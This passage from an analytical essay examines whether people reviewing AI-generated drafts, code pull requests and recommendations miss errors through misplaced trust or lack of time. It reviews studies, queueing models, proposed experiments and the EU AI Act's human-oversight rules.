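| Reading the draft | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Checking the record | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Writing or editing | 225 | 147 | 207 |
| Total | 355 | 331 | 331 |

Both doctors with a draft save 24 seconds, the first entirely by writing less and the second mainly by cutting the check by two-thirds, with only slightly less writing. A study that found no time saving would also leave it unclear how long staff spent checking. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that staff at a Dutch hospital wrote faster when they used drafts but took longer between reading a message and acting on it, which cancelled out the gain. They might have spent the extra time checking the record or just reading the draft.

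The amount of editing is no better a measure of checking. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a press release from July 2026, warns that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, so readers could get the impression that researchers watched doctors edit that many drafts.

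In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to draft replies to patients, using patients' messages and the replies that clinicians had sent between 2020 and 2024. They used nearly all of these conversations for training and tested the drafts on three sets with 700 messages in total. Another AI model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have had to add or delete. The best drafts would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%. According to the press release, the time doctors actually spend on editing has yet to be studied.

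By the same measure, using a colleague's reply as the draft would have reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians evidently differ a lot in what they tell patients, so a draft can need heavy editing without being wrong. A doctor who changes nothing may have checked a good draft carefully or not checked it at all.

For one of the test sets, four nurses had ample time to answer 300 messages and were asked what they would include if time were unlimited. Their replies averaged 53 words, while replies that clinicians had sent to 300 other messages during normal work averaged 55. This comparison doesn't test automation bias, because the writers and messages differed and nobody had a draft. But it suggests that researchers shouldn't expect clinicians to write longer replies when they have more time.

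A pilot with summaries of patients' hospital stays, rather than replies to patients, shows more directly why light editing is not reassuring. NYU Langone Health tried AI-drafted summaries on 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed them flagged more inaccuracies in the AI's, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. The junior doctors may have trusted the polished text or been busy.

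### An experiment that could separate the causes

The missing experiment would apply the two-speed design to written replies. Each doctor might answer 30 messages in a mock record system, 20 of them with correct drafts. For each of the other ten, the test messages, the researcher would prepare a draft containing one error. A doctor would see the faulty draft for five test messages and answer the other five unaided, and the researcher would swap the two sets between doctors. One in five of the drafts shown would then be wrong, close to the share in the simulation by Biro and colleagues.

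Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would have a short session of perhaps an hour, and the rest would have a long one. No doctor would do both, to avoid carry-over. The New York staff took about six minutes to write a reply, so 30 messages would take about three hours at that rate. The long session would need to last at least that long, probably over two sittings, and a pilot would have to confirm that this was ample time. Everyone would stay until the end, so that skipping checks would not let anyone leave early.

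The errors should require different kinds of checking. Some would conflict with the patient's record, as the ibuprofen advice conflicts with the warfarin. Others would conflict with the patient's own message, as with the blood clot, or leave out a necessary warning. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to notice.

Graders should ask what the patient would do after reading the reply. For the ibuprofen message, they would ask whether the doctor told a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. If the researcher counted only whether the draft's wrong sentence remained, unaided doctors would score almost perfectly because they never saw that sentence. Using a fixed question for each message would also limit the influence of length, which could otherwise reveal to graders which replies began as drafts.

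The system would log which parts of the record each doctor opened and when. If doctors in the short session open the medication list less often with a draft than without one, but those in the long session open it equally often either way, lack of time would be a good explanation for the missed checks. If doctors in the long session also open it less often with a draft, they are skipping checks they have time to make, either because they trust the draft or to save effort. If doctors open the list but still approve the ibuprofen, the unaided replies would show how often doctors miss the interaction without a draft.

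The researcher could separate trust from effort by adding another group that has a long session and sees the medication list beside each draft. This would make checking easier without giving the doctors any new reason to doubt the AI.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the simulation. Suppose faulty drafts raise the error rate by 15 percentage points more in the short session than in the long one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researcher would need roughly 350 replies to test messages for each of the four combinations of draft and session length. If each doctor answered five test messages with a draft and five without, this would take about 140 doctors, not counting the group with the medication list on display. The exact number would depend on how much doctors differ in their susceptibility to faulty drafts.

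## Code review backlogs: what a long queue does to checking

A reviewer with a queue decides how to divide the time between items, unlike one with a countdown on each item. Someone with an hour to review sixty AI drafts can hurry through all of them, check a few carefully and skim the rest, or leave some until tomorrow.

How reviewers divide their time affects how many errors get through. Suppose six of the sixty drafts contain an error, and finding it takes a six-minute check. A reviewer who checks every draft for one minute finds none. A reviewer who checks ten at random and approves the other fifty unread finds one on average, and one who can guess which ten are riskiest might find all six. All three average one minute per draft, so average review time is a poor guide to how well people are checking.

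### Why checking less can be rational

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory to people who review AI output. If items arrive at random, the average wait before someone starts on a new one is:

Wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

Here s is the average time a person spends on an item, including any later repair of errors that got through. ρ is the share of the person's working time that the items take up, and c is the standard deviation of the time per item divided by its average.

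Suppose c is 1 and a doctor spends eight minutes on each message. If a message arrives every twenty minutes, spending an extra minute checking each one raises the average wait from about five minutes to seven. If one arrives every ten minutes, the same extra minute raises the average wait from 32 minutes to 81.

In this model, checking a draft in a congested queue delays everything else so much that a rational reviewer checks only the riskier drafts and spends less time on those. Skipping checks during a backlog, as when stakes are low, is therefore not in itself a sign of misplaced trust. But if reviewers check too little, the errors they miss come back as extra work. The model is purely mathematical, and real reviewers may behave differently.

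### What developers say about their backlogs

Software developers face this problem because AI can write code faster than people can review it. A developer submits a proposed change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others.

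Since AI-assisted coding began, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier. Pressure to review faster had grown for 42% and eased for 13%. It had become more common for 47% to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and less common for 19%.

To manage their attention, 57% of respondents concentrated on selected parts of a pull request, 41% decided at the start whether to review it in depth, wait for the author or skip it, and 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could contribute most. Fewer (34%) set aside more time. One interviewee used to review colleagues less strictly if their code usually worked, but now felt that every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. That reviewer trusted the code less than before, so shallower reviews do not always come from greater trust.

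Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help them review. Of those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But neither using AI for review nor seeing its comments was linked to less difficulty keeping up. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty (effect size 0.16).

The interviews suggest that backlogs drive people to use AI review. One developer built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Even if AI saves several hours for a developer with thirty reviews a week, that developer may feel further behind than a colleague with ten, so feeling behind does not show that AI review is useless.

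The survey gives good evidence of how common these experiences were among the people who answered, but only 9% of those invited did. The most overloaded developers may have been especially keen to reply, or too busy to. Comparisons with the time before AI also depend on respondents' memories. More importantly, Newman and colleagues did not measure how many defects reviewers missed, so the survey can't show whether backlogs increase automation bias.

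### What review records add

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had tripled and the number of reviewers had grown by half, so the average load per reviewer had doubled.

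| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest without it. Greater trust in AI-written code explains this pattern less well, because AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

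Still, a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, especially if an automated reviewer has already made the obvious points. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that many defects never lead to a reversal.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

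Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload, in which reviewers start to approve by reflex. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the AI would have approved more but inspected just as closely. This is doubtful, since people who trust a tool have less reason to inspect its work. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality. The longer delays suggest a backlog but do not show how long reviewers spent reading.

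### Experiments with waiting customers

No published experiment appears to have varied how many AI outputs reviewers could see waiting while holding the outputs' accuracy and the time per item fixed. The closest is in *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026), which asked people to recommend jokes to simulated customers. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants.

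In a study by Snyder and colleagues, participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes and chose one of eight others for that customer, either alone or with a better or worse algorithm to consult. The researchers told one high-load group that a customer would arrive every eight seconds on average and join a visible line of yellow circles. Participants earned a bonus for serving customers quickly, and the measured time included the wait in line.

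People were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when their workload was high and when the algorithm was better. Only those with both a high workload and the better algorithm served customers faster than people working without an algorithm. Following the better algorithm also improved the recommendations, so the extra reliance was not necessarily automation bias.

*Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that the effect of load grew over time because busy participants served more customers and so saw more of the algorithm's results. A long queue can therefore build trust as well as cause haste. The experiment also could not separate the effect of seeing a long line from the effect of having little time, because faster arrivals caused both.

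Some evidence suggests that seeing a queue in itself affects how fast people work. Masha Shunko and colleagues had people act as cashiers in a simulated shop, where they moved sliders to match the prices of groceries. Long and Tong (2023) explain in *Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* that cashiers on a flat wage worked more slowly when they couldn't see how long the queue was.

Shunko also found that cashiers work faster with their own queue than with a shared one, but this result did not replicate. In the original online experiment, median times were 15.6 seconds with separate queues and 18.0 with a shared one. Two replications, with about 250 people each, found almost no difference. The times were 21.7 seconds with separate queues and 21.9 with a shared one in the first, and 24.6 and 24.2 in the second. The replications did not retest whether seeing the queue matters.

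Purdue University's *In the Queue* describes the problem with a pilot study that led the researchers to use a simulation instead. The pilot compared one line with several at a volleyball ticket office, but the sellers could see the several lines much better than the single long one, so any difference in speed could have come from the arrangement or the view. *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, a study of real supermarket checkouts, used video recordings to track the queues because sharing a queue can also change its length.

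A code reviewer with a long queue can work faster by approving changes without checking them. Even then, reviews may take longer to come back. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) cites research in which reviews took longer when reviewers had more of them waiting, but that time can include hours when nobody was reading the code.

### Why busy shifts can look worse than they are

Radiologists also work through long lists, and hospitals record their mistakes. Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* describes a study in which specialists in brain and spine imaging read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts with errors and 34.1 on shifts without.

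But a shift with more scans has more chances for an error. Suppose half of all shifts have 20 scans, half have 60, and radiologists misread 1% of scans however busy they are. Shifts with at least one error would then average 48.5 scans and error-free shifts 36.0. That gap of 12.5 scans matches the one in the study, even though workload doesn't affect accuracy in this example.

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* avoids this problem by counting errors per thousand scans, and it still found more errors on busier shifts. Another study matched each misread scan with up to two correctly read scans of the same type by the same radiologist (Medical Xpress, 2023). The misread scans came from busier shifts but also took longer to read, as Yee reports in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*. If haste alone explained the errors, those scans should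 have taken less time. Harder scans probably take longer and cause more errors. The researchers also counted time from the end of the previous report, so interruptions would have made some readings look longer.

Busy periods may differ in other ways too. In the study with 46.6 and 34.1 scans, 59.6% of the errors were in scans of emergency patients or inpatients, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Tiredness can also be mistaken for overload. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports that trainee specialists misread 2% of body scans by day and 3% at night, even though the nights were less intense, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*.

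The number of code reviews a person has done can indicate either overload or experience. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that Chromium OS reviewers who had taken part in more reviews were less likely to spot security defects. They may have been tired or rushed, or ordinary reviewing may not teach people to find security flaws. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research in which less experienced reviewers instead let more defects through, and 54% to 56% of reviews missed bugs.

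New tools also complicate comparisons over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, the backlog grew just as AI took over much of the coding and reviewing, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the backlog's effect.

### When extra work arrives by chance

Sometimes a queue grows for reasons unrelated to the items under review. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government sped up its deportation decisions, and tens of thousands of immigration appeals reached the federal courts. Two of these courts received most of the appeals, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) found that the two courts then overturned lower-court rulings less often in civil appeals, which were unrelated to the surge.

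An appeals judge, like a reviewer of AI drafts, receives a finished answer and can let it stand. The extra immigration cases did not make the civil cases any easier, and courts that largely escaped the surge provide a comparison. One of the two courts had also overturned fewer rulings a few years earlier, when five of its thirteen seats were vacant.

However, nobody knows which lower-court rulings were wrong, so fewer reversals may not mean more missed errors. The result is also disputed. According to a summary on the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, Shay Lavie attributes the fall in reversals to one of the courts in a later paper and says the other coped by changing its procedures. In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) reproduced Huang's estimates with the original data but not with another database. In state courts, Howell found that each added judge was associated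 with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the reversal rate (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.3).

A company could get clearer evidence by planting known errors in some pull requests and assigning all pull requests to reviewers at random. Those sent to people with two reviews waiting would then be as difficult, on average, as those sent to people with twenty. Slow reviewers build up longer queues, so the researcher would also need to compare each person's busy days with their own quiet ones. Microsoft has tested a system that steers new reviews away from people who already have many open. It cut review times by 14% to 21%, but using it during the study would undo the random assignment.

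### An experiment with short and long queues

A controlled experiment could separate the effect of seeing a backlog from the effect of being short of time. For example, medical students might review one-line AI answers to patients' questions about medicines, with each patient's record available to check. Everyone would start with the same ten answers in the same order, two of which would contain planted errors. In the long queues, fifty more answers would follow, but only the first ten would count, so later tiredness could not affect the result.

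| Session | Drafts shown as waiting | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Short queue | 10 | 3 minutes on each |
| Long queue | 60 | 3 minutes on each |
| Long queue, free pace | 60 | 3 hours to divide as the student likes |
| Short queue, little time | 10 | 1 minute on each |

Except at free pace, each draft would stay on screen for its full time. Each session also needs a separate group of students working without AI, with the same number of questions waiting, because a backlog alone could make people careless. If wrong drafts add more errors in the long queue than in the short one, the cause must be the backlog itself, including the prospect of a three-hour session, because the time per draft is equal. If they add more only at free pace, students are probably rushing the early drafts to save time for later ones. If they add more only when students have one minute, the cause is a shortage of time.

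Because the drafts come in a fixed order, students can't postpone the hard ones as they could in a real queue. A separate version could let them do so and record which drafts they put off.

Like the proposed experiment on drafted replies, this one would need about 350 test answers in each arm of each session to detect a 15-point change in the automation effect. With two test questions per student, the four sessions would need about 1,400 students in total.

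The researcher could also vary trust by changing what students are told about the AI's accuracy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did this with a language model as the reviewer. The drafts' true error rate was 30%. When told it was 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when told the true rate. The model was following costs written into its prompt, so people might respond differently. If students told the lower error rate check less even with a short queue and three minutes per draft, neither a backlog nor a shortage of time can explain the difference.

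## Which remedy fits which cause

Warning reviewers about AI errors can persuade them to check more drafts, but they may still lack the time to do so. A shorter queue gives them more time, but they may not spend it on checking if they still trust the AI too much.

### An example with 60 drafts

Suppose a reviewer has 120 minutes for 60 AI drafts. (All the figures here are invented.) Reading a draft takes half a minute, and a full check against the record takes another three. Reading everything takes 30 minutes, which leaves time to check at most 30 drafts, or half of them. If a check catches 80% of errors and reading alone catches none, even a careful reviewer will miss at least 60% of the errors, unless they can guess which drafts are likely to be wrong.

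Now suppose the reviewer trusts the drafts and checks only 12 of them, or 20%. This reviewer misses 84% of the errors and finishes 54 minutes early. The result depends on whichever is smaller, the share of drafts the reviewer is willing to check or the share there is time to check:

Share of errors missed = 1 − 0.8 × min(share willing to check, share with time to check)

If a warning persuades the reviewer to check as many drafts as time allows, the checking rate rises only to 50%. Halving the queue to 30 drafts leaves enough time to check every one, but the rate doesn't rise if the reviewer still chooses to check only 20%.

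| Errors missed | 60 drafts | 30 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer willing to check 20% | 84% | 84% |
| Reviewer willing to check every draft | 60% | 20% |

The warning alone cuts the share of missed errors by 24 percentage points, the shorter queue alone does not reduce it, and the two together cut it by 64 points. A manager who tried only the shorter queue might conclude that workload was not a problem, even though shortening the queue after an effective warning would cut the share by another 40 points.

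Halving the queue also means finding someone else to review the other 30 drafts. It may be cheaper to make checks faster. If the relevant part of the record appeared beside each draft and a full check took 90 seconds, the reviewer would have time to check all 60. Quicker checks are also less tedious, so the reviewer might do more of them even without a warning. Some remedies for misplaced trust, however, take up time. In the alien puzzles, answering before seeing the AI's advice used up time for people who were already hurried.

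### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

The warning in the example works perfectly, but real warnings have had weaker effects. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two remedies for misplaced trust on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. In each of two tasks, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each one's fit for the job.

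The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it had not recognised an academic title. The overview page did not show these errors, so participants had to open the applicants' individual pages to find them.

One group read only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems can make errors and that they should check all the relevant information before deciding. A third group read instead that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

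| Measure | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second task | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

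The warning significantly increased some measures of checking, including the number of detailed pages opened in the first task and the time spent on transcripts in the second. Other measures did not change significantly. In the first task, the warned group spent less time on average on the applicants' main pages (121 seconds, compared with 234 for the group with basic instructions), so the warning may have partly changed where people looked rather than how much they checked.

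The warning did not significantly improve the choices, but every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more detailed pages chose better applicants, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5). Recruiters asked whether such a warning had helped might therefore say yes, even if their decisions were no better.

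Reminding people of their responsibility made them feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the reminder added little because people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated. They also cite flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

Participants had up to ten minutes for each task, a limit the researchers chose partly to imitate a heavy workload. But the average times on the different parts of the dashboard add up to only about seven minutes per task, so the average participant had time to check more. Because all three groups had the same limit, the study can't show whether the warning would have helped more with extra time.

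*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) measured the effect of warnings on wrong decisions more directly. In three experiments, people classified images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 images. It was wrong for ten images, all with the same 60/40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI.

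| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors on the ten images the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 | AI can help reduce human error | 30% |
| 2 | The same, plus a warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% |
| 3 | AI can help reduce human error | 35% |
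| 3 | The same, plus the warning | 32% |
| 3 | The same, plus the warning, but no recommendations | 4% |

There were only two possible answers, so for people with recommendations these error rates are also overreliance rates. In the first experiment, only the group told about the AI's 20% error rate did significantly better than the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the images with recommendations. The group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy did not differ significantly, so the data do not establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stating the AI's error rate works better than stating its accuracy.

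The general warning reduced errors significantly in the second experiment but not in the third. The two results can be consistent, because the third has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which makes it compatible with a reduction as large as the one in the second. Roughly combining the two results gives a reduction of about nine points, with a margin of about seven. Even if the warning helps, most of the error that the AI adds remains. In the third experiment, the AI added 31 points of error without the warning and 28 with it.

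Lack of time probably doesn't explain those 28 points. Vicente and Matute describe no time limit, and participants could check each recommendation by looking at the image just below it. Like the prescribing students, the participants seem to have skipped checks they had time to make. However, the online participants received a fixed payment, which gave them some reason to finish quickly.

People also didn't follow the AI out of a belief that it was almost always right. In the first experiment, the group told nothing about the AI's accuracy made the most errors, yet it gave the most accurate estimate afterwards of how often the AI had been wrong. It guessed 22%, and the true figure was 17%. A warning that only corrects people's beliefs about accuracy may therefore do little for those who already know roughly how often the AI is wrong but don't look closely enough at each case.

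### Extra time for doubtful answers

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the opposite remedy, more time. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, based on ten facts such as past failures and hours of study. They practised on 15 students and heard that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on screen. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

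Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student in different parts of the test, in random order. They could not move on until the time ran out, so agreeing quickly with the AI did not help them finish sooner.

Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds, which means the overreliance rate fell from 52% to 33%. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions whatever the time limit, so the extra time did not just make them more inclined to disagree.

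As in the alien puzzles, most of the overreliance under the short time limit remained under the long one. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the trend runs from about 1.5 to 27 points over the 15 extra seconds. The experiment also had no unaided group, so reduced automation bias may account for only part of the improvement.

Few organisations can give every case more time, so Rastogi and colleagues tested dividing the same average time unevenly between cases. Their 479 participants had 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. The average was 17.5 seconds, the same as in the comparison groups with AI. One group also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

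| Group | Seconds for low-confidence predictions | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time for all | 17.5 | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when confidence was low | 25 | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when confidence was low, and confidence shown | 25 | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. People did significantly better when they also saw the AI's confidence, which gave them a reason to use the time. But no group saw the confidence without the change in time, so seeing the confidence may account for all of the improvement. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without AI.

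This experiment also measures the effect of automation when time is equal. People with 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time without the AI and 37.5% of the time with a wrong, low-confidence prediction from it, a difference of 24 points. Showing them the AI's confidence reduced the difference to 18 points. Much of the harm therefore remained even though the researchers had judged 25 seconds sufficient for people working alone.

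It is less clear why extra time helped in the first experiment but not in the second. The second compared 25 seconds with an average of 17.5, a much smaller difference than between 25 and 10. The wrong predictions in the second experiment were also the AI's own mistakes rather than correct predictions that the researchers had reversed, so the evidence against them may have been less obvious.

### What EU law requires

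The European Union's AI Act addresses misplaced trust more explicitly than lack of time. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some recruitment tools. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, and interpret and override its output.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that competence includes adequate AI literacy (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*).

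Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes amendments up to 30 July 2026. A regulator could still argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that nobody can oversee a system "effectively", as Article 14 requires, at twenty seconds per case. Other EU or national laws may impose further duties.

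The closest thing to a staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule requires a second reviewer but does not specify how long either should spend, so two hurried reviewers could both accept the same mistake.

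Other parts of the Act could prompt providers and deployers to state caseloads. Providers must describe the oversight measures in their instructions, and deployers must follow those instructions. A provider could therefore recommend a maximum number of reviews per hour, although one that sells its system as a way to save time has little reason to. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. That assessment must describe how often they intend to use the system and how people will oversee it, so it would be a natural place to state the caseload.

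These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The leasing industry association Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

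The amendment also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) only requires them to take measures to support its development, partly because lawmakers considered the stricter duty too burdensome for smaller companies.

With 60 drafts to review in 120 minutes, the reviewer in the example would miss at least 60% of the errors even with excellent training, a clear warning about automation bias and full authority to reject drafts.

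### When lack of time creates trust

The main objection to dividing remedies this way is that trust and lack of time may not be separate causes. In the example, the share of drafts a reviewer is willing to check stays the same however long the queue is. In practice, a long queue may gradually make the reviewer less willing to check.

Rastogi and colleagues treat anchoring, or staying close to the AI's answer, as a rational trade-off between accuracy and time, which a deadline shifts towards the AI's answer. An observer could easily mistake this response to time pressure for a firm belief that the AI is right.

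A long queue can also distort what reviewers learn about the AI. Suppose three of the 60 drafts in the example contain errors, a rate of 5%. A reviewer who checks 12 drafts will find an error about once every two sessions. If the reviewer treats every unchecked draft as correct, the AI will appear to be wrong less than 1% of the time. A reviewer who uses the full two hours and checks 30 drafts will still find an average of only 1.2 errors per session, for an apparent rate of 2%. Both reviewers would trust the AI too much, partly because they didn't have time to find most of its mistakes.

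Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in the system's output and pointing out the ones people miss, which could correct this impression. They cite research in which people relied less on a system after seeing it fail in training. Unlike a general warning, a missed planted error shows reviewers that their own checking has failed, but it doesn't give them more time to check.

Habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. In the alien puzzles, people kept working quickly after the timer disappeared. Something similar happened after Vicente and Matute switched off their AI. People who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the kind of image it had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had used it with a warning and 6% for those who had never used it.

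Changing how much time people get can also reduce their trust in the AI. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people who got extra time for low-confidence predictions, without knowing why, agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence ones (84%, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random time). The researchers suggest that these people came to distrust the AI because they had extra time to examine only its least certain predictions. A remedy meant to relieve time pressure may therefore have made people too suspicious of the AI.

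This objection makes it hard to attribute any particular error to trust alone or haste alone. A warning still can't give a reviewer with time for 30 checks the time to do 60. But the objection affects how a clinic should test its remedies. Old habits could hide the benefit of shorter queues in a brief trial, and if doctors still have long queues, a warning may wear off as they go back to finding few errors.

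A clinic could test which remedy it needs by randomly assigning doctors to a warning, a shorter queue, both or neither, and recording for several months how often they open patients' records to check a draft. If only the doctors given both remedies check nearly every draft, the clinic needs both. If doctors given only the shorter queue gradually check more, their earlier trust probably came from the workload, and the clinic may not need the warning.
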